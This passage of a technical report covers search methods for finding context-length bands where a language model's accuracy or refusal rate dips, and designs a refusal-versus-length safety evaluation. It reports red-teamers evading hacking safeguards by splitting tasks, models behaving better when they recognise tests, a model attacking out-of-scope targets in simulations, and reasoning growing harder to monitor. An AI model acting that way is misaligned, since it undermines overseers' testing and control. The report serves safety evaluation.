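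The valley from 18,000 to 28,000 tokens lies within a single interval, so this method hits it 64% of the time. A valley that straddles two intervals is slightly easier to miss, because both draws can fall outside it. If a valley *w* octaves wide could start anywhere and the intervals are *h* octaves wide, the average hit probability is

w/h − (w/h)³/6,

provided *w* is no larger than *h*. For a 0.64-octave valley this comes to 60%, compared with 64% for an even grid with a random start and about 50% for five independent draws.

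Despite that small loss, jittering protects against faults that repeat. Suppose a system fails just below 8,000 tokens and just below every later doubling, in bands 0.2 octaves wide. A grid of lengths spaced exactly one octave apart hits either all of these bands or none, and it misses them all 80% of the time. Five jittered lengths all miss only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Jittered sampling can leave almost two intervals between neighbouring draws, so it is certain to hit a valley only if the valley is at least two intervals wide.

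### Boundary testing at known switch points

A tester who knows where the software changes method doesn't need to search the whole range. In a software engineering technique called boundary value analysis, the tester lists every threshold and runs one test just below it, one at it and one just above it. *DSpec2Test* (2026) explains that faults such as off-by-one errors often occur at the edges of input ranges. *A Comparison of Inquiry-Based Conceptual Feedback vs. Traditional Detailed Feedback Mechanisms* (2020) gives students the example of a program that accepts whole numbers from −100 to 100, where useful tests include −101, −99, 99 and 101.

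For Phi-3, this means testing prompts of 4,095, 4,096 and 4,097 tokens, each with a reply of about 500 tokens. The first two replies should turn into gibberish and the third should be normal, so these three prompts are enough to expose the fault.

The tool in *DSpec2Test* avoids contradictory settings by fixing one variable at an edge and leaving the others free. With Phi-3, it could pair a 4,095-token prompt with a reply too short to cross the threshold, so the tester also needs to ensure the reply is long.

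Boundary testing also suits late switches, since the old method is usually at its worst just before the change. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Microsoft's network. A heuristic called Demand Pinning sends every traffic demand below a threshold along its shortest path, then works out the best routes for the larger demands. Its worst inputs include demands slightly below the threshold, which are sent along their shortest paths even though they are almost large enough to have their routes optimized. An earlier analysis found that the heuristic could carry 30% less traffic than the best solution.

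This approach fails when nobody knows the threshold, as with a hand-off that a model learned in training. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes finding candidate boundaries when the specification is incomplete or missing, using distance measures to detect where similar inputs lead to very different behaviour. For a language model, a tester could look for neighbouring lengths at which replies suddenly become shorter or change format, then run boundary tests there.

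### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing needs no known threshold. It spreads new tests away from earlier ones that passed. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, used this procedure:

1. Run one randomly chosen input.
2. If it passes, draw ten random candidates.
3. Find each candidate's distance to the nearest earlier test, and run the candidate for which that distance is greatest.
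4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a test fails.

The method assumes that failing inputs lie close together. In the paper's example, a program checks whether *x* + *y* is greater than 3 when it should check whether the sum is greater than 4, so it fails in a strip where the sum is between 3 and 4. Once the input (2.2, 2.2) has passed, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice for the next test because it is so close to the first.

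Researchers sort failing regions into blocks, strips and scattered points. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) argues that these categories cover most other shapes too, with a circle counting as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. On a chart of length against difficulty, a valley confined to one difficulty level would be a block, and one that spans all levels would be a strip. Failures on unrelated prompts would be points. Spreading out the tests should help find blocks and strips but not points, because when failures are scattered, a pass gives no information about nearby inputs.

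Chen, Leung and Mak planted errors in 12 numerical programs and counted the tests needed to find the first failure. Adaptive random testing needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than ordinary random testing. In the five programs with a single input, which most resemble a length axis, it needed 42–45% fewer. For one of them, the average fell from 1,381 tests to 799. The two methods didn't clearly differ on two of the programs with several inputs. They didn't report the shape of each program's failing region, so their results can't show whether shape explains the variation.

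Much larger savings are impossible without some idea of where the failures are. A later paper also called *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that if a tester knows a failing region's size, shape and orientation but not its location, the best strategy is an evenly spaced grid, which can't cut the average number of tests by more than half compared with random testing. For a 0.64-octave valley in a five-octave range, random draws take about 7.8 lengths on average to hit the valley, so a tester who doesn't know its location can't average fewer than 3.9.

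Another paper titled *Adaptive random testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) objected that the evidence for the method came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 140 papers and found that only 26 of the 73 with experiments on programs used statistical tests. More than 55 studies used artificial faults, and 12 detected real ones. The survey concluded that the method works best when failures are rare and form a few compact regions in a space with few dimensions. Otherwise, it can perform no better than random testing, or worse.

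A single pass is also weak evidence when testing a language model. If the model is right 60% of the time inside a valley, a single item tested there will usually pass and direct the search away from the valley. A tester would have to run a batch of items at each length before counting that length as a pass.

### Two-stage refinement

Two-stage refinement handles noisy results better. The tester first runs a few items at many lengths, then runs many new items at the lengths with the lowest scores. This works if at least one first-stage length falls inside the valley and scores low enough to be retested.

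The comparison below gives each method 600 independent test items. It assumes that accuracy is 60% between 18,000 and 28,000 tokens and 90% everywhere else from 4,000 to 128,000, and that the tester knows the 90% figure. The tester judges each length separately and reports a valley if a length has more wrong answers than 90% accuracy would plausibly produce. For each method, the threshold is set with a Bonferroni correction to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%.

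**Doubling grid.** The tester runs 100 items at each of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. None of these lengths is in the valley, so all six scores should be about 90%, and any score low enough to suggest a problem would be a false alarm.

**Jittered sampling** picks one length at random from each of five octaves and tests 120 items at each length. One of these lengths falls in the valley 64% of the time, and when one does, 120 items are almost certain to reveal the drop.

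**Jittered sampling** picks one length at random from each quarter-octave interval, for 20 lengths in total, and tests each with 30 items. The valley contains two whole intervals, from about 19,000 to 22,600 tokens and from 22,600 to 26,900, so at least two lengths fall inside it. A length is flagged if at least nine of its 30 answers are wrong. This happens only 0.2% of the time at a length where accuracy is 90%, but 91% of the time at a length in the valley. The chance of flagging at least one of the two valley lengths is 1 − 0.09², or 99%.

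**Two-stage refinement** first tests the same 20 lengths with 15 items each, or 300 items in total. A length in the valley averages six wrong answers and any other length averages 1.5, so the four lowest-scoring lengths include at least one from the valley over 99% of the time. The second stage tests those four lengths with 75 new items each. The threshold is now 15 wrong answers out of 75, and a valley length averages 30.

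The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a shallower valley with 75% accuracy.

| Plan | Lengths × items | Finds a drop to 60% | Finds a drop to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling grid | 6 × 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Jittered, one length per octave | 5 × 120 | 64% | 62% |
| Jittered, four lengths per octave | 20 × 30 | 99% | 55% |
| Two-stage refinement | 20 × 15, then 4 × 75 | Over 99% | 86% |

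For the deep valley, refinement is barely better than jittered sampling with closely spaced lengths. Its advantage appears when the valley is shallow. With 30 items, a length with 75% accuracy reaches nine wrong answers only 33% of the time, so two such lengths give 1 − 0.67², or 55%. In the two-stage plan, exactly one valley length makes the shortlist about 43% of the time and both do about 49% of the time. The second stage then detects each shortlisted valley length with probability 0.87, for a total of

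0.43 × 0.87 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.13²) ≈ 0.86.

The last two rows count only the two lengths that are certain to be in the valley, so they slightly understate how well both plans work. Pooling neighbouring lengths would also help the plan with 20 lengths and 30 items. The doubling grid would easily find a valley elsewhere, such as one from 14,000 to 20,000 tokens.

### Why bisection can miss a valley

Bisection is a quick way to find where results change between passing and failing. The tester must start with a range that passes at one end and fails at the other. They check the middle, keep the half whose two ends give different results, and repeat.

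Suppose the model passes at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and also at 32,000, the midpoint on a log scale. The model passes at both ends of each half, so bisection gives the tester no reason to search further, even though there is a valley between 8,000 and 32,000. A tester who keeps splitting both halves anyway will eventually find the valley, but is then doing a grid search.

Bisection can locate the edge of a valley once another method has found a failing length. For example, if a model fails at 22,600 tokens and passes at 32,000, tests at successive geometric midpoints might show a fail at about 26,900, a pass at 29,300 and a pass at 28,100. The valley's upper edge would then be between 26,900 and 28,100 tokens. Each test needs enough items to give a reliable verdict, because one wrong verdict sends the rest of the search into the wrong interval. If each verdict is right 90% of the time,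 all three are right only 73% of the time.

### Gaussian-process search

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates a whole curve from a few measured points. At every length *x*, it gives an estimated accuracy μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested lengths and larger far from them. A tester can use it to search for lengths where accuracy is below a threshold θ, such as 75%.

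The best-known rule for choosing the next length is the "straddle", which *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) credits to Bryan and colleagues (2005). At each step, the tester runs the length with the highest value of

a(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|.

The first term favours lengths where the estimate is uncertain, and the second favours lengths where it is close to the threshold. After each test, the tester updates the curve and applies the rule again. With θ at 75%, three hypothetical lengths might compare as follows:

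| Length (tokens) | Estimated accuracy | Standard deviation | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 88% | 4 points | −5.2 |
| 24,000 | 80% | 10 points | 14.6 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 6 points | −3.2 |

The next test goes to 24,000 tokens. The model hasn't failed there, but its accuracy could plausibly be below 75%.

The rule is known to place too many tests at the ends of the range. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed multiplier of 1.96 with the square root of a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The random multiplier exceeds 1.96 about 15% of the time, so the search usually stays closer to the estimated threshold and occasionally explores more widely.

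A more serious weakness is the assumption that accuracy changes smoothly. If the Gaussian process assumes that accuracy varies only over several doublings of the token count, passes at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens leave it with little uncertainty about everything in between, and the search may never test inside the valley. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, found that sharp jumps cause problems even in regions the search does test. In a simulated genetic switch, searches based on Gaussian processes did not reach an F1 score of 0.95 in any run. Methods that only learned to classify which side of the boundary each point was on did much better.

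Betti and colleagues worked with simulations that always give the same output for the same input, and left noisy results for future work. The advantage of classification may therefore be smaller for language models, whose results can be noisy. They also warn that their method refines the boundary of a region the initial tests have found, and may miss a separate one. Random sampling did best early on for the most winding boundary they tried. A tester should therefore cover the whole range before refining.

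### Adaptive tests of language models

Researchers have recently started applying similar ideas to language models. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared ways to choose tests when some failures matter more than others. When limited to 50 tests, adaptive strategies achieved 66–86% of the best possible result, while uniform or random choice achieved about 24%. The paper recommends a form of Thompson sampling, which picks each test according to how likely it currently seems to be the most rewarding. These results still need replication on other benchmarks, and the paper cautions that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

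*ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses that concern by distinguishing individual failures from failure modes, which are groups of similar failures that reflect a lasting weakness. It uses earlier results to choose each test and aims to find as many different modes as possible within a fixed budget. *ProEval* (2026) combines the search for failures with estimates of overall performance. It also cites AcTracer, a 2025 method that tests language models by sampling in several stages.

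*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is the closest match to two-stage refinement. It first samples a few answers to every prompt, then ranks the prompts that showed no failures by how risky they look and samples the riskiest ones more. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three samples in a row, but 60 more samples have a 95% chance of revealing a failure. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, this ranking helped find more hidden failures for the same effort.

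These methods are good evidence that adaptive testing can reduce the effort of evaluating language models, but they aren't designed to map accuracy against input length. To find a valley, a tester would have to include length among the features that guide the search. Otherwise the method might find several failures at 20,000 tokens and group them by topic rather than by length.

### Cheap signals that the method has changed

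Some measurements can show where to look before anyone grades an answer. The most convenient is the number of reasoning tokens at each length. In *RELIC*, this number peaked and then fell as the models turned to guessing, so a tester could test more lengths around and beyond such a peak. A peak can also mark a hard band, as with R1 on 3-SAT, so it doesn't prove that the model changed its method.

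A shift in answer bias is another clue. If half the items at every length have the answer "yes", a model that starts saying "yes" 70% of the time has probably changed how it decides. About 47 answers at a given length are enough to distinguish 70% from the expected 50%, with the same 80% power and 5% significance level as before. This check needs balanced items but no grading of individual answers. It can miss a failing band where the model guesses "yes" and "no" equally often.

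If a router chooses the method, a tester can use its logs to find where the method changes. The tester plots the share of requests handled by each model, server or reasoning setting against input length. In the mixture model, this plot is an estimate of *s(n)*. A jump shows where to run boundary tests, and a gradual rise shows which range needs closely spaced test lengths. The logs don't record changes of method inside the model that receives the request.

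With an open-weight model, a tester can also compare internal activations, the values the network computes as it processes an input. For example, the tester can run similar items at closely spaced lengths, average the activations at each length, and look for a sudden difference between neighbouring lengths. Such a difference may only mean that different rules are active within the same overall method, as with the circuits for addition in Gemma. Patching activations from one length into a run at another would test whether the difference affects the answer.

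Written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

These signals concern the model's method rather than its results. A model may change its method without losing accuracy, so a tester still has to measure accuracy on both sides of the suspected change.

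### Confirming a band on fresh items

Searching for the worst lengths exaggerates dips, as does picking the worst cell from a published table. If there were no valley and the model were right 90% of the time at all 20 lengths, the lowest first-stage score in the two-stage plan would still average about 74%. Scoring the chosen length only on new items removes this bias, because those items were not used to choose the length. Combining them with the first-stage items would keep part of the bias. With 15 first-stage items at 74% and 75 new ones at 90%, the combined score would be about 87%.

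The tester should use new questions of the same kind as the originals and run them at lengths inside the band and on either side of it. If accuracy falls only inside the band, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop.

The tester should set aside the confirmation items before the search begins. After the search, but before running those items, the tester should fix the edges of the band and decide how large a drop would confirm it. If the search produces four candidate bands, the confirmation test needs a correction for four comparisons, as in the 600-item example.

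Karimi and colleagues build a similar check into XPlain. The tool starts from one input on which a heuristic does badly and extends the search to a region of such inputs. It then tests whether the heuristic does worse inside the region than outside it by more than chance would explain. A tester can do the same for a language model by drawing new lengths at random from inside and outside the suspected band. This tests the whole band, whereas new items at the original length could only confirm a drop at that length.

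## Designing a safety evaluation that can find a valley

These search methods help only if a safety evaluation varies the quantity along which the valley occurs. AI companies publish most of their safety tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Two major cards from September 2026 contain detailed refusal tests but give almost no information about how refusals change with length.

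### What current safety tests vary

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them divides its refusal tests into single requests and conversations. The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the conversations, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. Anthropic divided its tests the same way in its July card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies mainly on difficult conversations from real use.

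| Test | What the tester varied | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single harmful requests | Policy area and language | Tokens, effort setting |
| Anthropic, harmful conversations | Topic and scenario, such as 16 influence-operation scenarios with 10 conversations each | Turns, tokens, effort setting |
| Anthropic, simulated influence campaigns | Three levels of difficulty, eight attempts at each | Results at the two easier levels |
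| OpenAI, difficult real conversations | Topic | Turns, tokens, effort setting |
| OpenAI, attackers who adapt over several turns | Number of attempts | Turns and tokens per attempt |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated hacking tasks for Astra, as OpenAI reports them | Wording of the rules | Steps and tokens per run |

Developers pay more attention to context length when they test abilities than when they test safety. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds software from its documentation and a compiled copy, Fable 5.1's attempts covered context lengths up to 1 million tokens. But Anthropic reports the result as a single score of 87.6%, which could hide a valley at any of those lengths.

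OpenAI publishes curves showing how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning at different reasoning lengths, leaving out points with too few cases to be reliable. The same kind of chart would work for showing how refusals vary with context length.

Both cards also give reasons to test long interactions. Anthropic lists very long runs among the blind spots of its automated behavioural audit, and its reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. The UK institute has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in later turns, but its main readability analysis used single turns.

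### Which settings matter for which claim

A claim that a model cannot do something requires tests at the settings where it is most capable. Developers often use maximum reasoning effort for this, but more effort doesn't always help. On FrontierCode, a set of software tasks, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings. Its predecessor, Fable 5, did best on the Vending-Bench test at high effort, according to Anthropic's (2026) correction to its June card. Testing several effort settings avoids guessing which is best.

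Short time limits can also hide a capability. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. A six-hour limit, the longer of the two that Anthropic used on a different hacking benchmark, would have ended the attempt before it succeeded. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound and notes that longer runs could reveal more.

Refusals can also look like inability. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but 90% if refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons count as correct. To measure what the model can do, a tester should therefore use a version trained to refuse less, as both companies do for some tests.

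To support a claim that a model *will not* do something, an evaluation must test the settings where the model is most likely to do it. Small changes in settings can have large effects. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In Anthropic's conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) and 94% of the time with the one from Claude's own app. A developer who builds on the model without such a prompt should rely on the lower figure.

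Maximum effort may also be the wrong setting for these claims. OpenAI reports many of its alignment results at that setting, including the finding that Astra never tried to get around a blocked action. But in tests by the safety group Apollo Research, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum. If models behave better when they recognize a test, results at maximum effort could be too favourable.

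To show that a deployed system will cause little harm, testers need to measure both ability and willingness at the same settings, since harm can peak at a length where neither does. They also need to test the whole product. When a safety classifier flags a request about hacking, Fable 5.1 can fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic found that such fallbacks made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to another model for about 8% of tasks in its main index and included those answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Testers who record which model answered can report both scores and check whether any dip coincides with the switch between models.

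### A design for refusals against length

Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens and refuses 95% of harmful requests for most context lengths. The aim is to find any band of lengths at least half an octave wide (a factor of about 1.4) where it refuses only 80%.

| Stage | Lengths | Requests at each length | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20, half an octave apart | 30 | 600 |
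| Switch points | 9, around three known thresholds | The same 30 | 270 |
| Refinement | The 4 with the lowest refusal rates | 75 new | 300 |
| Confirmation | 3, inside the suspected band and on either side | 150 new | 450 |
| Harmless controls | The same 3 | 150 harmless | 450 |
| Repeats | The same 3 | 50 of the 150 harmful, two more times each | 300 |
| **Total** | | | **2,370** |

To search for a valley, the tester picks a random starting length between 1,000 and 1,414 tokens and multiplies it by the square root of two at each step. A start of 1,200 tokens gives lengths of 1,200, 1,697, 2,400 and so on up to about 869,000. Jittered lengths would be less suitable here because neighboring lengths could differ by almost a factor of two.

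The same 30 requests appear at every length, so differences between requests can't create a dip. The added text should resemble a record of an agent's earlier work, and the request should always come after it. The judge should see only the request and the reply, because judges can miss harmful content in long texts.

This search would miss a band as narrow as Phi-3's (0.19 octaves) 62% of the time. The tester therefore asks the engineers for every switch point, meaning a length at which the system changes how it handles a request, such as where a router picks a different server, the position encoding changes, or the software starts to summarize older text. The example assumes switch points at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, with tests just below, at and just above each one. As with Phi-3, some of the requests should call for long replies.

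In the refinement stage, the tester sends 75 new requests at each of the four lengths that had the lowest refusal rates in the search stage. The tester flags a length if the model complies with nine or more of the 75, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm just below 5%. If results are independent and one tested length lies in the band, the two stages together flag that length about 92% of the time.

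This calculation assumes that the refusal rate is constant outside the band. If the rate declines steadily as inputs get longer, the longest inputs could fill all four places. The tester should then choose the lengths whose refusal rates fall furthest below the overall trend.

In the confirmation stage, the tester runs 150 new requests at the flagged length and at half and double that length, or further away if the band looks wider. The dip counts as a valley only if the refusal rate is significantly lower than at both outer lengths. A real band of the target depth would pass all the stages almost 90% of the time. If the lowest rate is at the longest length the model accepts, the tester can report that the rate falls but can't show that it recovers.

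The harmless controls should require the same skills as the harmful requests. They show whether the model's overall refusal rate changes at that length, and whether it can still do the work. The repeats show whether particular requests fail every time or only occasionally, and running them on another day may also reveal differences between servers. Repeats shouldn't count as extra requests in the significance test.

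The tester needs 255 different harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. The full evaluation uses about 320 million input tokens if the suspected band is near 100,000 tokens, and could use as many as 900 million if the band is close to the top of the context window. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, that is between $1,600 and $4,500, plus the cost of writing requests and grading replies. Testing agents costs more because they may reread the whole context at every step, although caching can greatly reduce the extra cost.

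### What to report and when to retest

A safety evaluation should report more than a single average, because an average can hide a valley. For example, OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the average doesn't show whether the 8.5% it failed to refuse are spread evenly or concentrated at certain lengths.

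The design above could produce a summary like this:

| Item | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| Average refusal rate across 20 lengths | 94% |
| Lowest confirmed refusal rate | 80%, at about 109,000 tokens (95% interval 73–86%, 150 requests) |
| Range tested | 1,200 to 869,000 tokens |
| Largest untested gap | 0.5 octaves |
| System tested | Model version, effort setting, system prompt, safeguards and fallback models |

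Testers should publish the full curve with the summary, including an interval and the number of requests at every length. They should calculate the lowest rate only from the confirmation requests. The untested gap is the widest a valley could be without containing a test point. A grid of 1,000, 32,000 and 1 million tokens has a gap of five octaves, however many requests the tester runs at each length.

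Perfect scores also need confidence intervals. On Claude's own app, the model gave harmless responses to all 300 of Anthropic's harmful election requests, and Anthropic reports this as 100% with no interval. Even if those 300 were a random sample of such requests, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. If the tester divides the same number of requests among many lengths, the uncertainty at each length is greater.

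Results also need an expiry condition, since a new model is only one of the changes that can create or move a valley. A tester should also retest after changes to:

- the router, the safety classifiers or the fallback models;
- the maximum context length or the position encoding;
- the way the software summarizes older text;
- the compression of the model's weights, which makes it cheaper to run.

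Some of these changes happen quickly. Anthropic dated its Fable 5 card June 9, 2026, and by June 11 it had changed the behaviour of one group of safeguards. A new product can matter just as much. On September 29, less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. These agents may build up much longer histories than ordinary chats, so refusal results from short conversations may not apply to them.

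A small change doesn't always require repeating the full search. After a router update, a tester could repeat the 270 runs around the switch points, add runs around any new thresholds, and recheck the bands confirmed earlier. A new model or a longer context window justifies another full search.

### Is it worth the cost?

A search of 2,370 runs along one axis would be a small addition to the evaluations developers already run. Anthropic's behavioural audit uses about 4,100 investigations per model, each of which can contain dozens of conversations. OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks.

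The objection is much stronger when testers search several axes at once. Repeating the full search at each combination of five effort settings and four conversation lengths would take 47,400 runs. A tester could instead search each axis separately and then try random combinations, but this could miss a valley that appears only at one combination of settings.

This design also can't reliably detect rare harms. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs. Even if the rate were ten times higher in some band of context lengths, 150 requests in that band would produce only about one case on average, with a 39% chance of none. For harms this rare, a developer can also check live traffic and record the context length of every incident.

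### Would so many comparisons cause false alarms?

If a tester reported the lowest of 20 scores without checking it, chance dips would produce false valleys. In this design, a dip counts as a valley only if it passes the refinement stage and then falls significantly below both outer lengths on new requests. If the refusal rate were the same at every length, well under 1 in 1,000 complete searches would report a valley.

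Searching more axes or testing more models increases the risk of finding a dip by chance. A flaw in the test can also produce a false but statistically significant dip every time. For example, if the text added at one length discusses crime, the model may become more cautious at that length. Using different texts in the confirmation stage guards against this. A flagged length that fails confirmation wastes at most a few hundred runs.

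### What if users rarely reach the weak band?

This is a good objection for ordinary quality. If 2% of requests fall in a band where accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, average accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. A developer could reasonably choose to fix a smaller problem that affects everyone first. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model, so a flaw in the fallback would matter little to most users. The right measure of ordinary quality is accuracy at each length, weighted by how often users reach that length.

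Weighting results by traffic is misleading when someone may look for the weak band. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in general but only 60% in a band that contains 0.1% of traffic. The weighted average is still 98.96%, but a person who finds the band succeeds 40% of the time on each attempt and 78% of the time within three independent attempts. Misuse tests should therefore report the worst confirmed band. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers applies the same principle to repeated attempts, since Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

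Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, and its testers sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but the testers got past them by splitting tasks into parts that each looked harmless. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit this way, though a weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results on their own. An attacker could also search for weak spots by varying the length of a prompt, which would take less effort.

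Counting requests also underestimates how often agents reach a band. If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and works until it reaches 500,000, it passes through every length in between, unless its software shortens the history. Even if few tasks start at 100,000 tokens, every long task of this kind has some steps near that length.

### What if the valley moves with every release?

A result for one version may not apply to the next, so a published map of weak bands would soon be out of date. This is a reason to automate the search and repeat it for each version. Later searches should take less work than the first because the developer can reuse the code, the added texts and the harmless controls. If each search uses a new random starting length, repeated searches will also gradually cover lengths that earlier ones missed.

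The harmful requests are harder to reuse. If they enter the training data, a model may learn to refuse those particular requests at every length and still fail on others. OpenAI guards against a similar problem in its fixed set of jailbreaks by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model it did not use to generate training data. For the same reason, the tester should keep the 150 confirmation requests private and replace them once a developer has used the results to change the model.
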